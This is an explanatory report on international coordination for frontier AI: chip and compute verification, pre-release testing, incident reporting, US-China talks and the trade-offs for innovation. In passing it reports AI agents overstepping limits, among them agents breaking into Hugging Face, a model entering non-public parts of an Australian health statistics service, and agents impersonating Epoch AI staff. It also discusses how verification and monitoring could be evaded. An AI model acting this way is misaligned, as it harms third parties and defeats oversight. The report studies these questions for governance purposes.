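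Chips could keep their own records and sign them with a secret digital key. Nvidia and others already sell chips with some of the necessary security features, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these would withstand a hostile government. Researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024. If a flaw is in the hardware, the owner may have to replace the chip.

### Tests before release, and forbidden uses

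A release is public, so anyone can check whether a developer published its test results first. It is much harder to know whether the model on the developer's servers is the one that passed, or whether staff have been using an untested one for months. To prevent a swap, testers could take a hash of the model's weights and later rerun a random sample of its answers in the sealed facility. But the *Summary* (2026) from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, warns that AI abilities are advancing faster than evaluators can test them.

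Testing an AI system can expose the developer's weights and the testers' secret questions. Someone who steals the weights has the whole product, whereas an inspector doesn't acquire a missile by seeing it. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some chips, lets two parties use their secret data in an agreed calculation without showing it to each other. The UK's AISI has tried this for safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit.

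Cankaya thinks a forbidden use is the hardest breach to detect, because the model, the chips and the data centre may all be legal. Only the requests and answers show whether someone is using a chatbot to write advertisements or foreign propaganda. A sealed facility could search a sample of these exchanges for signs of forbidden work, but they include customers' private conversations and perhaps military plans. Few governments would let a rival's software read those, even if it could report only "yes" or "no".

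A small operation could also escape notice, since a few chips can produce a lot of propaganda. If the model is open-weight, its users may not need a monitored data centre. Governments would often have to trace such operations back from their victims, as they do with ordinary cybercrime.

### Staff who speak up

Training a frontier model takes many people, any of whom might report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini credits 1,254. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 95%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government planning to cheat would therefore use a small, carefully chosen team, which will become easier as AI does more of the engineering.

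Baker and colleagues suggest showing employees some of what their employer has declared, so they can recognise a lie. Inspectors would meet them in person at regular intervals, so the employer couldn't easily silence them. Rewards and anonymous reporting would also help. To protect trade secrets, inspectors would ask only about matters the agreement covers. These programmes need no new technology, but they work much less well in countries where an employee's family might suffer for what the employee says.

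### From designs to working systems

Satellite images, company records, whistleblower schemes and cloud providers' billing data are available today. Chip tracking would mostly need cooperation from companies that already know where they send their products. Devices for checking individual tasks are only now reaching the prototype stage.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a pilot that records the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the work to check it. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers and invited a government-funded team to try to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes both its failures and its successes. Both companies hope to sell or spread this technology, so the team's findings will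 be better evidence than the companies' descriptions.

A rack holds far fewer chips than a data centre, which can have hundreds of thousands. Cankaya thinks the monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For Google's Omaha site, which Epoch AI values at $9 billion, 1% would be $90 million. Counters built into chips are further from being ready. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would be another four years before enough chips had them.

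### Reporting what went wrong

An incident report is useful if it lets people elsewhere protect themselves and avoid the same mistake. It should therefore cover:

- the model and version, the tools it had, and which safeguards were off;
- when the incident began, when staff noticed and when they told others;
- what the system did and who was affected, including people abroad;
- the likely cause and what is still uncertain;
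- what the developer has repaired and what others should do;
- what the developer left out, and whether outsiders could investigate.

The cause of an accident matters as much as the damage. AISI's *Incident Report* on the accident in its hacking tests says that the institute had disabled some safety filters and allowed internet access. The agents hadn't escaped from a closed test environment, as CyberScoop noted, so stronger containment would have helped OpenAI in July but not AISI.

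A full report takes time. Redwood Research found that OpenAI's understanding of the Hugging Face break-in was still changing while outside investigators examined it. Developers should send a short warning quickly and correct it later.

Existing schemes classify incidents in different ways. The EU's Code of Practice sets developers' reporting deadlines by type of harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and counts loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, separates incidents, which cause harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. Nuclear regulators rank events by severity from 1 to 7, so the public can tell a minor fault from a disaster.

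These differences affect what other countries learn. The warning that OpenAI's staff received on 27 June was well worth reporting as a hazard, but it involved no harm, so a scheme based on harm would probably have excluded it. The common classification that the Paris signatories favour in principle would need to cover such warnings too.

Companies have many reasons not to report incidents. A report can bring fines, lawsuits and bad publicity, and may help a competitor or an attacker. The company that reports most honestly may also look the most dangerous. Attack Surface AI relayed an anonymous OpenAI insider's claim that "related incidents have been happening for a while", but an unconfirmed claim like this is hard to act on. Aviation has a better arrangement. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and doing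 so often lets them avoid a penalty.

States may stay silent about an accident to protect a secret programme or avoid looking weak. In 1986 the Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until two days later, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. An AI accident leaves no radiation for other countries to detect, but its victims can report it. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a report on agents that had probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff during another organisation's safety test. An international body that takes reports directly from victims can compare them with what developers admit. The safety channel between Washington and Beijing could carry urgent warnings, but neither government would have to use it.

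### Harder to check than plutonium

Sceptics think the comparison with nuclear arms control is far too hopeful. Plutonium is rare and radioactive and has few peaceful uses, whereas there are millions of AI chips and nearly all of them do ordinary work. Cankaya and colleagues, who want verification to succeed, agree that computing power has many more civilian uses than bomb material. A country can also copy a model in minutes, which it can't do with plutonium. And unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year.

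Research is even harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could develop a forbidden training method on a small secret cluster and then use it in a large, declared training run. Inspectors might see nothing unusual unless they examined the training method itself, which is one of the developer's most valuable secrets.

These are strong objections to an agreement that depends on catching every violation, but they matter less if the agreement covers only the largest training runs. A run that takes 30 days at New Carlisle would take about eight and a half years at a secret 10 MW site with similar chips. If training methods keep getting three times more efficient each year, a violator would do best to wait two years and then train for 11 months, finishing about three years after deciding to cheat. Ten secret sites working together would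 need only about ten months, but investigators would be more likely to find at least one of them.

Verification also doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the two-country example where rushing caused damage of 1, a country facing a careful rival got 7 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If the rival noticed in time and rushed too, the cheating country would get 5. A country would then do better to keep its promise as long as the chance of early detection was above 50%. If a country caught cheating also lost trade or access to chips, a lower chance of detection would be enough.

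The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* reaches similarly hopeful conclusions under pessimistic assumptions. It concludes that countries could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and that they could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Little such effort was under way when the paper appeared, and the 2026 prototypes are still small.

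False alarms could do as much damage as missed violations. A hash might fail to match because someone cheated or because a memory chip failed, and the mismatch alone doesn't show which. If inspectors checked a million tasks a day and wrongly flagged one in a million, they would average one false alarm a day. Cankaya warns that treating every alarm as a violation would soon wreck the agreement, while dismissing them all would give cheats an excuse. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to respond to an alarm, starting with a request for an explanation, then a closer inspection, and perhaps a temporary shutdown of the chips involved.

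## Two powers, a group of willing countries, or everyone

An agreement on inspections or alarms binds only the countries that join it, and no country has to join. Negotiators who want every country to join therefore have to settle for what the least willing government will accept. As a result, agreements with many members tend to contain few real duties.

Agreement gets harder quickly as the number of countries grows. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of accepting a demanding clause, such as inspections of its data centres, and decides independently. Two countries would both accept it about 90% of the time, and ten would all accept it about 60% of the time. The chance that all 193 members of the United Nations would accept it is about one in 20,000. Real negotiators do better because they can trade favours, pay reluctant governments or let some of them opt out.

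The number of countries an agreement needs depends on what it is meant to do. The United States and China build most of the leading models, so they could slow most frontier training. They would need help to track chips, because the key manufacturers are in Taiwan and the Netherlands. Warnings about runaway AI agents are most useful if every country gets them, because the victims could be anywhere.

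### Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they discussed an official dialogue on AI but didn't formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless.

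Twelve days later the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the two countries now had an AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for them to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China's Commerce Ministry confirmed that the first AI dialogue had taken place during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Because AI is part of the trade talks, negotiators can exchange a concession on safety for one on tariffs, and a dispute over tariffs could delay the talks on safety.

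Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had reached no formal AI agreement. The next day both governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs in the summit overall and few details in China's one-page statement. But it quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability depend less on the two leaders.

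The two governments use different names for the dialogue. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, calls the dialogue's subject artificial intelligence. According to CBS News, the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed on that term. The difference could matter because Bessent later described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's "SI models". A government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could say that the model involved wasn't superintelligent.

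It is unclear whether the November round took place. Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the United States had begun work on a new round, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected it to cover testing advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary listed neither subject. A week after the speech, the governments still hadn't announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

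The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. According to the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His wording is close to that of the September call for control of frontier AI, which China didn't sign. The Chinese Foreign Ministry also said Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out that the ministry described no specific safety mechanism. The readout doesn't mention any result from a November round either. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng.

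Earlier that day Trump had told the Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that governments must manage very carefully. Reports differ on what he said next. In IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, he opposed "any form of robust regulation". In *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish agency Anadolu, he opposed any "globalist" regulation. Only the first version would also rule out strict American laws. "Globalist" fits better with his speech to the United Nations in September, when he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. In both versions he added that the United States wouldn't allow anyone to control or stifle the technology.

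### What each government wants

The United States objects to global rules largely because it wants to stay ahead in AI. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, described a race to build the best technology, make American systems the world's default and secure the supply chains. A government that sees AI this way has little to gain from a body in which other countries could outvote it. Some people who want AI development to slow down share part of this view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a safety slowdown but wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger.

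China says it takes safety seriously, but it objects to measures that would stop it from catching up. If both countries froze development, the United States would keep its lead. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok that China regards America's "zero sum" thinking as the main problem. American policy gives China some reason to think so. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reported that, days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips.

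Both governments also have a reason to talk even without goodwill. Bessent said the dialogue should protect both countries from AI's risks and prevent misunderstandings. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two sides only to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first.

### Would the channel work?

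Direct lines between the United States and China have sometimes failed in the past. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

A channel works better if both sides know in advance when to use it. Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to tell each other at once about any accidental nuclear detonation. From 1988 each side also gave at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, through centres staffed day and night. The AI channel has no public rules on who will staff it, which incidents count or what a government should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists,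 fears that without shared criteria a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

A government also can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead, the channel would have been of little use at first, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks the alert system could build confidence but says companies are missing from the plan. To fill that gap, each country could require its developers to tell the government about an escape within hours.

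Other countries would still depend on what the two powers chose to tell them. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Australia would not have learned of the incident through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

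Even so, a bilateral deal could do some things that a larger group can't. Each power could accept the same limit on training at the same time, and each would have the means to punish the other for breaking it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, suggests starting smaller, by sharing technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a deal that depended on the two of them would be fragile because both will eventually leave office.

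### Groups of willing countries

A group can start work without waiting for governments that don't want to join. The most practical example is the International Network of government testing bodies, whose members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They have run joint tests and written shared guidance without signing a treaty. Members can skip an exercise, as the United States did in July 2025. That year the Network replaced "safety" with "measurement" in its name, which probably makes membership easier for the present American government. The change also makes the Network an unlikely place to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

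The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, works at a more political level. Its leaders began talks on AI in Hiroshima in May 2023 and by October had agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers. Since 2025 companies have been able to use a common OECD questionnaire to report how they follow the code. More than 50 countries have joined a group of "friends" of the Hiroshima process. These countries had little part in writing the code, but involving them might have made it take longer than five months.

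The United States launched Pax Silica, a different kind of group, in December 2025 to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals to chips and energy. Bean reports in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it had 24 member countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by August 2026. Its texts illustrate the trade-off between breadth and depth. In June, 35 economies signed a general statement about AI's opportunities. On 15 November, far fewer signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits governments to protect particular kinds of technology.

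Early reports disagreed about how many governments had signed. The Financial Times counted nine, and EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) repeated that figure. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) shows that the State Department's list has ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

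The declaration covers critical infrastructure, including ports, power grids and data networks, and sensitive technologies, meaning goods, software and knowledge that could give a hostile government a military advantage or economic leverage. The signatories promise to enforce their own protective policies more strongly and propose five working groups, including one on security and resilience. None is specifically about testing models or keeping them under human control.

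The money is also uncertain. In March the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) couldn't establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. A related plan to check cargo in Panama capped each award at $50 million, but its public listing gave the total funding as $0.

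### Stepping stones or rival camps

The declaration doesn't name China, but China sees itself as the target. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. It argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and lose the signatories' companies a market, and that a few countries have no right to define AI governance for all of humanity. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but American supporters also describe the project as directed at China. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) says the project aims to build a coalition to compete with China.

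Small groups of countries have sometimes grown into global ones. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which limits the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. In 1990 they agreed on a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and today every UN member belongs. In 1989 the G7 founded a body to fight money laundering. It started with 16 members, and China joined in 2007.

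Other groups were never meant to grow this way. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom. Its purpose was to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, so the Soviet Union couldn't have joined by behaving well. CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The ozone and money-laundering groups set conditions that any country could meet. A testing group could do the same by admitting every country that lets outside evaluators examine its frontier models and shares serious incident reports. China might refuse, but the other members would be following the same rules. Pax Silica has published no conditions under which China could join, and its purpose makes it hard to imagine any.

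Defenders of Pax Silica could answer that it is still useful for safety, because it brings together many of the countries that make and ship chips, and inspectors need those countries' help to count them. Bean acknowledges that critics find it non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and odd in leaving out Canada and Mexico, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. But if governments use chip records mainly to deny chips to China, China will have good reason to reject the same records as a means of verification, and more reason to build an industry whose chips outsiders cannot count.

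Countries can still belong to more than one camp. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, which signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety, as Pax Silica members. Six of the nine countries in the International Network signed in San Francisco. Governments in both kinds of group could try to keep safety testing separate from the contest over supply chains, so that China could join the testing without accepting that contest.

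### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess the evidence every year without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. The first is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can make binding rules, and both exclude military AI from their work.

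The United States opposed even this. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Assembly could go ahead because it doesn't need unanimity to appoint experts. But a panel can't assess models whose makers won't share data, and the American government has more influence over those makers than the 117 countries combined.

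The Security Council, which discussed AI on 23 September 2026, has much more power on paper because its decisions can bind every UN member. The United States and China each have a veto, so the Council can't order either to do anything against its will. It can still act against dangers that both fear. In 2004 it unanimously required all states to pass laws to keep terrorists and other private groups from getting nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every state to punish people who use AI to help make such weapons, but it wouldn't restrain the governments that wrote it.

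In July 2025, at an annual conference in Shanghai, China proposed its own global body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in the city and a strong emphasis on helping developing countries. At the following year's conference, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. An organisation open to all fits China's complaint about small circles of countries. It could also give China considerable influence over the standards, so the United States is unlikely to join.

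### The institution in the Call for Control

The leaders who signed the September call asked UN members to explore an international institution with three jobs: to set standards, to enable verification, and to bring states together when AI reaches agreed capability thresholds. Supporters of such plans often compare them to existing organisations, three of which are especially relevant:

| Organisation | What it does | What gives it force |
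|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Reviews published research and sums up what scientists know | Governments approve the summary line by line, so they can't easily dispute it afterwards |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons | Treaties oblige states to admit inspectors, and its board can report a violator to the Security Council |
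| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports, and audits national regulators | Countries can refuse flights from states that fall short |

An IPCC for AI would help if governments' main problem were disagreement about the danger. The IPCC works because scientists anywhere can measure carbon dioxide and publish the results, but much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies that make them, and they can withhold it. The IPCC is also slow, with its last full cycle of reports running from 2015 to 2023, while open-weight models catch up with closed ones within months. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has shown that experts can work faster. It appeared in January 2025 and again in February 2026, with short updates in between.

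The IAEA comes closest to doing the verification job, but its inspection rules are poorly suited to AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only to sites they choose to offer. An AI inspectorate would have to begin with the most powerful countries, because they have the frontier models. When the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, sanctions followed, but the United States or China would veto any sanctions against itself.

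The agency's history also shows that inspectors need more than access to declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had inspected. In 1997 member states agreed on inspections that cover more places and information than before, but each state can decide whether to accept them.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) may be the best template for standards. It can't fine anyone, so countries enforce its standards. In December 2015 the United States judged that Thailand's aviation regulator didn't meet them, and Thai airlines couldn't start new services to America until the regulator passed in April 2025. An AI version of ICAO could audit national testing bodies, and member countries could refuse models from countries whose testing bodies failed. This would work for a closed model whose developer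 wants foreign customers, but it would do much less about open weights, which people can download without any government's permission.

None of the three organisations has the third job, which is to bring states together when a model reaches a capability threshold. Suppose states agreed to meet within two weeks whenever a model could do a month of skilled research without help. Someone would first have to decide whether a model had reached that threshold, and METR couldn't even settle how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle. Once the states met, they could order further tests and warn hospitals and banks. They could delay the release only if the developer's home country had agreed in advance to give them that power.

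These difficulties are a reason to divide the work. The UN's panel could assess evidence, the International Network could develop testing standards, and the United States and China could begin verification with each other. A single institution would be tidier but could take a long time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 13 years after the IAEA was founded. Separate bodies could start sooner, although each might leave the most awkward decisions to the others.

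### Sovereignty, legitimacy and power

A state that joins a treaty is using its sovereignty, even though some critics object that an international institution would take decisions away from governments that answer to their own voters. The state can usually limit what it gives up. A country that can't follow an ICAO standard may tell the organisation how its own rules differ. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave with three months' notice if it thinks its supreme interests are in danger. These options make joining easier, but they weaken the agreement. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

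The sovereignty argument for an agreement is stronger for countries without frontier developers, because they already live with decisions made abroad and an agreement might give them some say. For the United States, the gain would have to be information about China, and it can't expect to see inside Chinese data centres if it lets nobody into its own.

Legitimacy is a problem even if every government keeps the right to leave. Countries without AI developers could be bound by rules they had no part in writing. A Kenyan hospital, for example, might lose a free model because the US and China decided open weights were too dangerous. The international anti-money-laundering body has faced this complaint for years because it judges many countries that aren't members, and banks may become more suspicious of the countries it lists.

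Giving each country one vote would create the opposite problem. Nearly 200 governments could impose duties that fall mostly on two of them, and those two would probably leave. Existing organisations compromise. On the IAEA's 35-seat board, the outgoing board chooses 13 members, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. An AI body could require two majorities for important decisions, one among all its members and one among those with frontier developers. With only two countries at the frontier, the second requirement would give each a veto, but neither could write rules for everyone else without the support of most members.

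The objection about concentrated power would apply even to a body that every country had freely accepted. An organisation that could inspect every data centre and stop any training run would be a tempting target. A government that captured it could block its rivals' projects and spare its own, and a thief who broke into it might find the world's most valuable models in one place. The countries that founded it could also use safety rules to keep newcomers out.

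Careful design can reduce these dangers. One organisation could set the standards and another carry out inspections. Inspectors could work through sealed facilities of the kind Cankaya proposes, so that they never hold copies of the models. A treaty could expire unless its members renewed it every few years, so that emergency powers didn't become permanent by default.

Supporters add that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies and two governments that most of the world can't vote out. This is a good argument for an inspectorate with narrow powers, but a much weaker one for a single international laboratory that would be the only place allowed to build the most powerful systems. Such a laboratory would end the race between countries, but no rival could resist whoever controlled it.

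## Coordination without halting innovation

Even if nobody abused an international body, the tests, reports and delays it imposed would burden developers and their customers. The fourth premise of the argument for coordination is that this burden on innovation is acceptable. Whether it is acceptable depends on what the rules would stop, and people who argue about "slowing AI down" often have different rules in mind.

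### From reporting to prohibition

Governments could agree on any of five measures, which differ greatly in what they stop:

| Measure | What has to stop | For how long | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Nothing | No time | All development and use |
| Testing before release | The release of a new model | Usually weeks | Training, internal research, use of existing models |
| Conditional delay | Release of, or further work on, a model that crosses a capability threshold | Until its safeguards are good enough | Everything below the threshold |
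| Pacing | Development faster than an agreed rate | As long as the agreement lasts | Development at the agreed rate |
| Prohibition | All development of a forbidden kind | Until governments lift the ban, perhaps decades later | Existing models and permitted uses |

Prohibition can fairly be said to halt innovation, at least in the kind of AI it covers, but reporting requirements clearly do not. A company that must tell a government about an escaped agent within a day loses some staff time and perhaps some reputation, but it can keep training models.

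Conditional delay is hard to classify because nobody knows beforehand how long it will last. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed that a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous abilities should pause some of its research and notify other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once adequate safeguards were in place. The delay would last a month if the safeguards took a month to build, but it would work like a prohibition if nobody knew how to build them.

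Pacing AI development can cause only a modest delay. The computing power used for frontier models doubles about every six months. If governments agreed to let it double only once a year, developers would be using four times as much as today after two years, instead of 16 times. But if training methods kept getting three times more efficient each year, developers would need only about two years and nine months to make the progress they would otherwise have made in two years.

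### Six weeks of testing

Suppose every frontier model had to spend six weeks with outside testers before release. That would be generous by current standards, since METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol ready in late June 2026, GPT-6 Astra by October and GPT-6.2 Astra by early December, so a leading developer might bring out a new model roughly every ten weeks. The effect of the test depends on whether the developer may work on the next model in the meantime:

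| | No test | Six-week test, other work continues | Six-week test, all work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time between releases | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 16 weeks |
| Releases in three years | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Delay to the ninth release | None | 6 weeks | 54 weeks |

A rule that only delays the release of each model slows innovation far less than one that also freezes training. If developers keep working during a six-week delay, users get each model six weeks late but the rate of progress hardly changes, whereas the delays add up if work stops. However, a rule that applies only at release does nothing about accidents during internal tests.

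The extra delay could be shorter than six weeks. METR studied an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks before its release, while Anthropic was still developing it. Testers who start early can do much of their work without delaying the release, but they still have to check that the final version hasn't changed in ways that matter.

A company that delayed a release by six weeks for testing would lose more ground if its competitors didn't do the same. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, expects models that significantly raise the stakes "every couple of weeks", in a comment quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. At that rate, competitors would release about three such models during the delay. If every company waited six weeks, the order of release would stay the same. But if closed models had waited and Chinese open-weight models hadn't, Kimi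 K3.1 Pro's lag would have been 22 days instead of 64.

Repeating a test in several countries could be a greater burden than the test itself. If five countries each tested a model for six weeks, one after another, they would delay its release by 30 weeks. By then, its developer might have three newer models. Testing at the same time would cut the delay to six weeks, but someone would still have to pay for five tests. Mutual recognition would avoid both the added delay and the added expense, if the countries trusted one another's testers enough to accept their results.

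Even a single test is worth the delay only if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the cost of waiting. Suppose a new model is worth $100 million a week more to users than the old one, so a six-week delay for testing costs $600 million. If there is a 1% chance that the model would do $100 billion worth of damage, and the test would catch the problem 60% of the time, the expected saving is also $600 million and the test breaks even. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% should therefore oppose the test, and someone who puts it at 5% should strongly support it.

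### What past rules have cost

The AI industry has recently had delays of about this length. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general release and offer it in limited-access tiers, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But officials made these decisions with few published rules, so the delays are a poor guide to how disruptive a test would be if developers could plan for it.

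Drug regulation has a much longer record. After Congress required proof in 1962 that drugs worked, the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman blamed the law, though introductions fell in Britain too. But shortly before the law passed, an American reviewer's demands for more evidence had kept thalidomide off the market. In other countries the drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children.

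Some of the delay came from a shortage of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge drug makers fees and hire more staff, and reviews became faster. The economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from the quicker access, and lost no more than about 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. An AI testing body with too few people could likewise cause delays regardless of how strict its tests are, which is a risk for the European Commission's small evaluation unit.

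The comparison with medicines has limits. A drug trial takes years because patients need time to get better or worse, whereas much AI testing takes days or weeks. But AI systems, unlike drugs, can change after approval.

The EU's privacy law, GDPR, is a less comfortable example for supporters of regulation. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store around the time the law took effect in 2018, and estimated that it drove out about a third of existing apps and halved the number of new ones. This is strong evidence that digital rules can suppress innovation. But GDPR covers even a hobbyist's app, while a frontier testing rule would apply to a dozen or so companies.

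Testing also costs money. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that its AI rules would add roughly €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9%, to the cost of a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. This forecast doesn't cover frontier models.

Fixed evaluation costs burden small firms most. A $2 million evaluation adds 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $10 million one. Governments can reduce this burden by exempting small models or paying for the tests. American drug makers pay more than $4 million to have a new medicine reviewed, but a small company can get the fee waived for its first application.

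Open-weight developers can't monitor a model's users or withdraw the model after release, however much money they have. A rule that required every developer to do so would amount to a ban on open weights.

Rules can also keep a testing method in place after better ones appear. American law required animal tests for new drugs until Congress removed the requirement in 2022, 84 years after the original act. AI methods become outdated far more quickly. A treaty written in 2024 around tests in which models answer questions might not have covered agents, which caused the accidents of 2026. Giving each technical standard an expiry date would help, provided the parties could agree on a replacement.

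### What developers and users might gain

Supporters claim that common rules would also help innovation, partly by replacing many tests with one. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can already use a single audit of a medical device manufacturer's quality controls. Maggie Chen and Aaditya Mattoo found in 2008 that regional agreements on product standards generally increased trade among members, but that common standards could reduce exports from countries outside the agreements. The gain from shared testing is still hypothetical for AI, because no country has agreed to accept another's tests of frontier systems.

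There is better evidence that predictable rules help. The economist Ariel Dora Stern studied high-risk medical devices and found that the first product of its kind spent 7.2 months longer in American review than the next one. Novel technology explained little of the difference, but approval times fell once the regulator published clear guidelines. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be first, as one would expect if an unpredictable wait hurts them most.

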